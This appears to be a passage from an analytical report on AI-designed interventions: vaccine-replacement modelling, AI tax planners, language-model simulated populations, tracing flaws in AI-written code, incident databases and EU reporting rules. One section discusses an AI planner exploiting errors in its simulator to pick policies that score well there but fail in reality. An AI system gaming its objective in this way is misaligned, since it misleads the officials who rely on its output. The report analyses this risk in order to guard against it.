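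Lipsitch (1999), in *Bacterial Vaccines and Serotype Replacement*, had used a compartment model to warn that trials could understate this replacement. In a trial in the Gambia, 79% of vaccinated children carried types the vaccine did not cover, compared with 42.5% of unvaccinated children. The first large efficacy trial, in California, found no increase in serious disease from those types, but only a small part of the community had been vaccinated. Lipsitch argued that under wide use, unvaccinated people would also carry more of those types and pass them on. He recommended trials that randomise whole communities.

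*Dynamic models of pneumococcal carriage* (Melegaro, Choi and colleagues, 2010) forecast the effect of mass vaccination in England and Wales by dividing people into those carrying a vaccine type, another type, both or neither. The inputs included monthly swabs from 489 people and national records of *invasive disease*, in which the bacteria enter the blood or another normally sterile part of the body. The model also needed a figure for how strongly the types compete. Only the United States had data from before and after mass vaccination, and these suggested that carrying a vaccine type gave just 15% protection against picking up another type.

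In *7-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination in England and Wales*, Choi, Jit and colleagues (2011) refitted the model to the first three years of British results. They now estimated the protection at 96%, which meant that removing the vaccine types would let other types spread far more.

| Predicted change after ten years | First forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Disease from types outside the vaccine | +28% | +90% |
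| All invasive disease, under-fives | −63% | −42% |
| All invasive disease, over-65s | −42% | −7% |
| All invasive disease, all ages | −38% | −9% |

A short calculation reproduces both totals. Before vaccination, the seven types caused 52% of cases and the other types caused 48%. In both forecasts, the seven types disappear within ten years. If cases from the other types grow by 28%, total disease falls to about 61% of its old level, and if they grow by 90%, it falls to about 91%. Almost all the difference between the forecasts comes from one number, which the researchers took from another country.

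Choi and colleagues suggest that the American data were misleading because they included many children with mild illness who never went to hospital, a group in which disease from other types had not increased. The American data for hospital patients looked more like the British data.

The revised forecast was also sensitive to its assumptions. It predicted 5,700 fewer cases over ten years, assuming that hospitals were getting better at reporting the disease. Without that adjustment, the same model predicted 1,300 more cases than with no vaccine.

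Britain switched to a vaccine against 13 types in April 2010, so nobody could check either ten-year forecast directly. Early results were better than the revised forecast. By 2009–10 invasive disease among people aged 65 and over had already fallen by 19%, partly because a type that the model left out had declined. *Rapid Spread of Pneumococcal Nonvaccine* reports a later fall of 56% across all ages under both vaccines. *Rapid increase in non vaccine serotypes* (2018) estimates that the two vaccines prevented 38,366 cases in 11 years, but warns that other types were spreading quickly and reducing the benefit, mainly among adults.

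The modellers had correctly identified replacement as the mechanism, and Melegaro and colleagues had warned that it could cancel the vaccine's benefit. But the modellers misjudged how strong replacement would be, and this became clear only after Britain began using the vaccine.

### Taxes and sharing rules designed by AI

People designed both vaccines and the programmes that delivered them. In the following examples, an AI system chose the policy by testing possible policies in a simulation.

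*The AI Economist* (2020), from a team at the software company Salesforce, describes a small simulated economy. Workers with different skills gather materials, trade them and build houses for money. They learn by trial and error how to earn the most for the least effort. Another learning program, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket and learns which rates produce the best combination of equality and productivity. It keeps adjusting the rates as the workers change their behavior in response to them.

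The planner's tax schedule raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no taxes. It also balanced the two better than US federal tax rates or a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and had a higher top rate than either. People recruited online then played a simplified version of the game. With these players, the AI's taxes lost much of the advantage they had in the simulation. They balanced equality and productivity about as well as Saez's formula, though they did better on a measure that gives extra weight to the poor.

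These economies were tiny. In *The AI Economist* (2021), a follow-up with the same main title, the planner scored more than 12% higher than Saez's formula on equality times productivity with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten. Another follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), presents its work as a proof of concept and advises against using its policies in the real world.

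In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sought a rule for dividing money that people would vote for. Players in its game receive unequal amounts of money and decide how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows, and the rule divides it among them. Dividing it equally made contributions fall over time, because players who gave nothing got the same share as everyone else. Other rules paid players according to how much they gave, or what fraction of their own money they gave.

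The researchers trained simulated players to imitate real people's play, then trained an AI system to find a rule that the simulated players would vote for. This rule partly made up for unequal starting amounts and paid little to players who contributed little of what they had. New groups of real players tried both it and the alternatives, and a majority preferred it.

This is better evidence than a simulation alone, because real people could have rejected the rule. But they played short games in small groups with little at stake, while a country's taxpayers would have years to find loopholes. A rule that most people vote for can also still treat a minority badly.

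More recent planners use language models. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model repeatedly revises the tax rates of a simulated economy. It achieved a better social outcome than the three alternatives, including Saez's formula. The households were simulated, so the advantage might shrink with real people, as the AI Economist's did.

### Populations made of language models

Writing rules for thousands of simulated people is hard because the researcher has to anticipate everything that might affect their decisions. With a language model, the researcher can instead describe a person and a situation, and the model produces a decision.

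*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) applies such simulations to emergency planning. Each simulated person has a character, a history and some information about the emergency. In each round, a language model decides whether that person evacuates or passes on a message. Each message reaches a random 70% of the population. Officials can compare what happens with and without warning labels on rumours. The designers chose the 70% figure, and it strongly affects how fast rumours spread.

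*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that most work of this kind has not been calibrated against records of real populations' behaviour. Researchers have usually checked whether the simulated behaviour looks plausible or matches laboratory experiments.

Comparisons of simulated people with real people have had mixed results. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tested simulated players in games where members of a network choose whether to cooperate. Groups of these players cooperated about as much as groups of people, but the individual players did not behave like individual people. The paper concludes that such simulations cannot currently replace human experiments. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reports that simulated people tend to vary less than real ones, and that their average behaviour is sometimes wrong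 too.

Too little variety among simulated people is a serious fault in a simulation of wide adoption, because the simulation can be right about the average person and still miss a harm. Suppose 100 people have savings in a bank, and each withdraws the money once enough others have done so. One person withdraws whatever happens, the next after one withdrawal, the next after two, and so on up to 99. The first withdrawal triggers the second, the second triggers the third, and the bank loses every customer. If a simulation instead gives all 100 people the average threshold, about 50, nobody withdraws first and the run never starts. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed examples like this in 1978.

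Newer language models may imitate people better, but developers mostly train them to be helpful and follow instructions, which does little to make them as varied, stubborn or careless as the public.

### When people adapt

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people behave differently when the rules change. This is the *Lucas critique*. For example, people who get a tax refund in spring may spend most of it at once. If the government starts paying refunds monthly, they may budget differently, and the old pattern will no longer hold.

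The AI Economist partly answers this objection, since its simulated workers learn to respond to each new tax. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax bills. But they could respond only in ways that the simulation allowed, which did not include emigrating, hiring an accountant or voting the planner out.

The critique applies more strongly to populations of language models, because they learned from text that people wrote under existing policies and may reproduce reactions to the old rules. They have the least text to learn from when a policy is truly new, which is also when a simulation would be most useful.

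### When the planner finds the simulator's mistakes

An AI planner can make a modelling error much more harmful by searching for policies that score well because of it. The computer scientist Karl Sims noticed the same problem in 1994, when he evolved virtual creatures to swim and walk. He warned that evolution would favour creatures that exploited any bug in the simulated physics that gave them free energy.

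Suppose a government has only tried top tax rates up to 40%. In that range, taxable income falls by half a percentage point for each point of tax, and the simulator applies the same ratio to higher rates. But once the rate passes 50%, people start to move or hide their money, and taxable income falls by three points for each further point of tax.

| Top tax rate | Revenue in the simulation | Real revenue |
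|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 | 32 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 70% | 45.5 | 10.5 |

Income without tax is 100. A planner using the simulator and free to choose any rate up to 70% will choose 70%, and revenue will be two-thirds lower than at 40%. An official using the same simulator to choose between 30% and 40% would not encounter the simulator's error.

The policy that scores best in a simulation owes part of its score to luck, as does the molecule with the highest predicted safety. Searching also tends to lead the planner away from familiar policies and towards ones nobody has data on. Melegaro and colleagues compared only three ways of introducing one vaccine, which left little room for these problems, but an AI planner may try millions of policies. An unusual result like the AI Economist's high top tax rate deserves a check in a different simulator, even though it isn't evidence that the planner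 exploited an error.

### Making simulations more trustworthy

Researchers can vary the assumptions and keep only policies that work under all the plausible ones. With *R*₀ between 3 and 7, Frey's results range from halving the harm to doubling it, so a government would know that it had to measure *R*₀ first. Varying an assumption works only if the range tested includes the true value. The first pneumococcus forecast listed a range of 0% to 50% for the protection that one type gives against another, but the later British estimate was 96%.

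They can also test a model on past policies. Flasche, Le Polain de Waroux and colleagues (2015), in *The Serotype Distribution among Healthy Carriers before Vaccination*, did this with a much simpler pneumococcus model, which they compared with results from several rich countries. It assumes that the vaccine types disappear, that other types replace them completely among carriers, and that those other types stay as dangerous as before. If the vaccine types cause a share *d* of disease and make up a share *c* of carriage, disease then falls to

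(1 − *d*) / (1 − *c*)

of its old level. With *d* = 75% and *c* = 60%, that is 62.5%. If *c* were also 75%, the vaccine would achieve nothing. It helps only because the types it removes are more dangerous than their replacements. *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae* found a pattern consistent with this in children. Between 2002 and 2023 the share carrying the bacterium hardly changed, while invasive disease fell from 4.8 to 2.86 per 100,000.

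Past policies are a weaker test for language models, whose training data may include the results. A model that appears to predict the 1993 outbreak in Greece may only be repeating an account of it. A fair test needs a policy whose results appeared after the model's training data ended.

The most reliable check is to publish a forecast before each stage of a rollout and compare it with what happens. Three years of British data were enough to reveal the error about pneumococcus. But officials have to measure the right thing. In Frey's simulations, every level of rubella vaccination reduces birth defects at first, and any increase comes only after about 15 years, when unvaccinated children reach childbearing age. During those years, a government that counted only affected babies would have become more confident in the programme and expanded it.

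The model also shows that the share of young women who are still susceptible changes earlier. Blood tests in Athens had found that share rising by the mid-1980s, several years before the epidemic. Greece could have vaccinated those women if anyone had been comparing the results with a forecast.

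## Records of what AI designed and who received it

Trials, side-effect reports and comparisons between regions can show that a product does harm. To find out whether AI-designed products do more harm than others, researchers also need records of which products AI designed and how many people received them.

To compare the risks of AI-written and human-written programs, investigators need to know how many of each are in use. Suppose they find dangerous faults in 30 payroll programs that AI wrote and 60 that people wrote. If AI wrote 1,000 of the 5,000 programs in use and people wrote the rest, the fault rates are 3% for AI and 1.5% for people, and AI looks twice as risky. If AI wrote 4,000 of them, the rates are 0.75% and 6%, and people's programs look eight times as risky as AI's. If nobody recorded who wrote each program, investigators know only that 90 of the 5,000 are faulty and can't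 calculate separate rates for AI and people.

Outsiders could not settle the dispute over Amazon's outages for the same reason. The records that exist differ between drugs, code and policies.

| | Can investigators identify the product? | Is there a record of AI's role? | Do they know how many received it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Yes, by name | In the company's files, and sometimes in its publications | Roughly, from prescriptions and insurance claims |
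| Open-source code | Usually, by program and version | Only if the AI tool left a mark and nobody removed it | At best, from download counts |
| A company's private code | Seldom, from outside | Only if the company keeps one | The company may know |
| Policy | Yes, from the published text | Seldom in public | Usually, from the population it covers |

The FDA does not classify drugs by AI use, but doctors could still link an injury to the AI-designed drug rentosertib by its name. The lack of classification matters only when researchers want to study AI-designed drugs as a group. Similarly, anyone could read Porto Alegre's ordinance on water meters without learning that ChatGPT had drafted it. Code is the hardest to trace, since an insecure login page may have no name and no known author.

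### Tracing flaws back to AI tools

Most programmers store their code in Git, a system that records every change, or *commit*, with its author and date. Some AI coding tools sign their commits by listing themselves as a co-author or using their own email address. These signatures are weak evidence because, as *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out, Git's author details are self-declared and a tool's name may also be a person's. The paper looks for AI tools in commits that repair security flaws, so an AI signature in a program's history may mark the repair of a flaw rather than its cause.

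Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tries to identify the commits in which AI-written code introduced security flaws. (*Vibe coding* means having AI write a program and accepting the code with little or no reading.) The tracker starts with public security advisories, which are notices about known flaws. It finds the commit that repaired each flaw, then uses Git's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. If that commit has the signature of one of 40 AI tools, a language model examines the code to judge whether the commit caused the flaw or merely changed the same file.

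By 24 March 2026, when its published coverage ends, the tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories from the previous 11 months and linked 78 flaws to AI tools. It rated 43 of the 78 high or critical in severity. One, in a program called MyTube, let people gain administrator access without logging in.

The true number is almost certainly higher. Only 24% of the advisories came with a repair, so the other 35,600 or so could not have produced a case, even if AI wrote the code. The method also misses private code, unpublished flaws, and AI tools that leave no signature. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, estimates in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that open-source software has roughly 400 to 700 cases, five to ten times as many as the tracker detects.

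Zhao's main example is OpenClaw, an AI assistant whose developers relied heavily on AI to write its code. It has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm that AI caused only about 20 of them because the developers had removed most traces of AI tools. If AI caused all 300, OpenClaw alone would raise the total from 74 at the time to about 350. The estimate is plausible, but it depends heavily on how typical such projects are.

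### Why the count is not a rate

The number of cases that a tracker finds is roughly

amount of AI-written code in use × flaws per unit of code × share of flaws detected and traced.

The tracker found six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could have occurred because AI-written code became less safe, because programmers used more of it, or because more of them used tools that leave a signature in the code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounted for 27 of the 35 March cases. According to Zhao, it always leaves a signature, while the suggestions that GitHub Copilot makes as a programmer types leave none. If two tools cause the same number of flaws, but one leaves a signature in all its code and the other in only a tenth, the first will appear to cause ten times as many.

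The count also can't show whether AI-written code is safer than human code. Zhao told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the remaining advisories are cases where the team could not detect AI, not necessarily cases where people wrote the code. Zhao added that Claude Code appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. The 78 cases are 0.17% of the advisories, so a naive comparison would make AI-written code look about 24 times safer than its share of commits would predict. Zhao does not find a large safety advantage credible and attributes the low count to gaps in detection.

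Counting only advisories with a repair cuts the 24 to about six. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from timing, because the 4% describes recent commits, while many newly published flaws are in code that people wrote years ago. A fair comparison would use AI-written and human-written code of the same age.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programmers working with coding agents, separated commits by how they were written, so it could calculate a rate of new security warnings for each group. The researchers ran an automatic security scanner on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits people and AI wrote together and 0.12 for commits people wrote alone.

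This is much better evidence than the tracker's count, but it has weaknesses. A scanner's warning is not a confirmed flaw, and programmers may choose vibe coding for different kinds of work. Counting by lines could also mislead, because if AI takes twice as many lines to build the same feature, the gap per feature is twice as large as the gap per line.

Researchers can also try to recognise AI-written code by its style when it carries no signature. *AI Code in the Wild* did this for more than 7,000 code changes linked to published flaws, and Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* says the tracker's team is building a similar method. Detection errors tend to hide real differences between AI and human code. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 changes, and 2% of its changes are faulty, against 1% of people's. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of AI's changes but wrongly flags 5% of people's. A third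 of the 1,350 flagged changes are then human work, and the flagged group looks about 1.65 times as faulty as the rest instead of twice. The error would be harder to predict if the detector had learned to associate careless code with AI.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review each submission. According to McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, the database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, many of which describe the same incidents.

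Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well this database tracks the risk from driverless cars. California is an unusually good place to check this, because companies testing such cars there must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The database, which relies on media coverage, recorded at most four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions in a month.

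The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", first using the database and then using the official reports. Over 85 months, the two sources gave the same phase 15.3% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

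Much of the disagreement comes from months in which the press reported nothing. In the database, 46 of the 85 months fall in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", but companies reported collisions in every month, so none of those 46 could match. The database was still a poor guide in the other 39 months, when it agreed with the companies' reports 13 times and chance would have produced about eight matches.

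Mileage records are also needed to tell whether cars have become safer or there are just fewer of them. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database hardly changed, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall as the cars drove more miles, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can get more from the database than a formula can. By reading the reports, they identified when Waymo and Cruise, two driverless-car companies, expanded or stopped. But they had already analysed the official data, so this was not a blind test. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* proposes estimating trends in harm and exposure separately, and calling a risk "unclassifiable" when the data are too poor.

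A driverless car is an AI system, so these incidents do not involve AI-designed interventions in the sense used here. Incident databases are likely to be worse at capturing harms from AI-designed interventions, because a journalist who covers a driverless car crash knows that AI was driving, while one who covers liver failure in patients on a new pill may not know that AI designed it.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines AI incidents to include injuries that the development or use of an AI system causes indirectly. That definition could cover a patient harmed by an AI-designed drug, but the injury would be reported as an AI incident only if whoever reports it knows that AI designed the drug.

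### Proposed reporting systems and existing duties

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), propose a reporting system for AI modelled on those for medicines and transport. Companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could report lesser ones. The researchers fear that a broader duty would discourage cooperation or overwhelm officials with poor reports. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), want governments to collect the exposure figures this system lacks, namely how many people use an AI system and in which industries, and to link them to incident reports.

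Both proposals are mainly about AI systems in use. Counting a chatbot's users would not show how many people run programs it wrote or take a drug that another AI system designed.

Existing reporting duties often apply to a product regardless of who or what designed it. Drug companies must pass on reports of suspected side effects, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products with digital elements to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. These rules cover AI-designed products but do not require anyone to disclose that AI designed them.

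The EU AI Act has the opposite gap. Article 72, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it has certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, or is part of certain regulated products. The Act's definition of monitoring, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to experience with "AI systems" that providers put on the market. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, also applies to high-risk AI systems. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

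The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. This definition excludes pills and payroll programs that follow fixed rules, even if AI designed them. A program that uses machine learning to rank job applicants would fall under the monitoring duty because of what it does, whether AI or people wrote it.

The Act may cover the AI system that produced a design, but general coding assistants are not on its high-risk list, and Article 2 exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, which may include many drug-design programs. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including some that a model causes indirectly. A lawyer might argue that this covers a disaster caused by code the model wrote, but even if a court agreed, someone would first have to find out which model wrote the code.

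The Act also requires a mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*). This requirement does not cover molecules. Source code is arguably text, but a mark in it could easily disappear when a programmer edits or compiles the code.

### Would provenance labels help?

A *provenance label* records where something came from. For an AI-designed product, it could include the AI system and version, the date, and any changes people made afterwards. A label with just "AI" on it hides differences between systems. For example, if one model version produces twice as many flaws as the others but wrote 5% of AI-written code, it raises the overall flaw rate of that code by only 5%.

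The most serious objection is that labels add little if investigators can already track the product. This is largely right for a single drug. If rentosertib damages the heart, investigators need only its name to find the patients and warn their doctors. It is also right for a faulty software library, since a company that keeps a list of its programs' components can search for the affected version without knowing whether AI chose it.

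The objection is much weaker when a flaw recurs in products that have nothing else visibly in common, such as login pages that contain the same mistake but are coded differently. If the model and version were recorded, owners would know which pages to check. Reviewers could also use a label to pool drug side-effect reports by AI platform, although grouping the drugs by chemical structure or target might work better.

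The work involved in keeping records depends on who does it. A coding tool can sign a commit automatically, but keeping that information as people copy and rewrite the code takes more work. For drugs, the manufacturer could describe AI's role once, when it applies for approval, so doctors would not need to fill in an extra box. In the United States, that would mean a few dozen descriptions a year for newly approved drugs. A description would also suit doubtful cases such as zasocitinib better than a yes-or-no answer.

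Programmers can easily remove a signature, as OpenClaw's did. A voluntary system therefore makes the tools and programmers that are most open about using AI look worst. Requiring companies to keep their own logs would make records harder to remove, but would do little about code that volunteers publish anonymously.

Companies may have good reasons to remove references to AI from their products. Patients might refuse a useful drug because its label mentions AI, and customers might distrust an AI-written program even if engineers had reviewed it carefully. McGregor notes that accident records can help a company improve its products but can also expose it to product-liability claims. Stein and colleagues write that usage data can reveal users' private information or help competitors.

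Confidential records would avoid some of these problems. A drug regulator could hold the descriptions without printing them on the packet, and still use them to look for patterns across drugs. But independent researchers could not check the regulator's work. A company can start keeping records of its private code without a regulator, by logging which model wrote which lines and where the company installed them. If somebody later discovers that a model tends to write insecure payment pages, the company will know which of its pages to test first.
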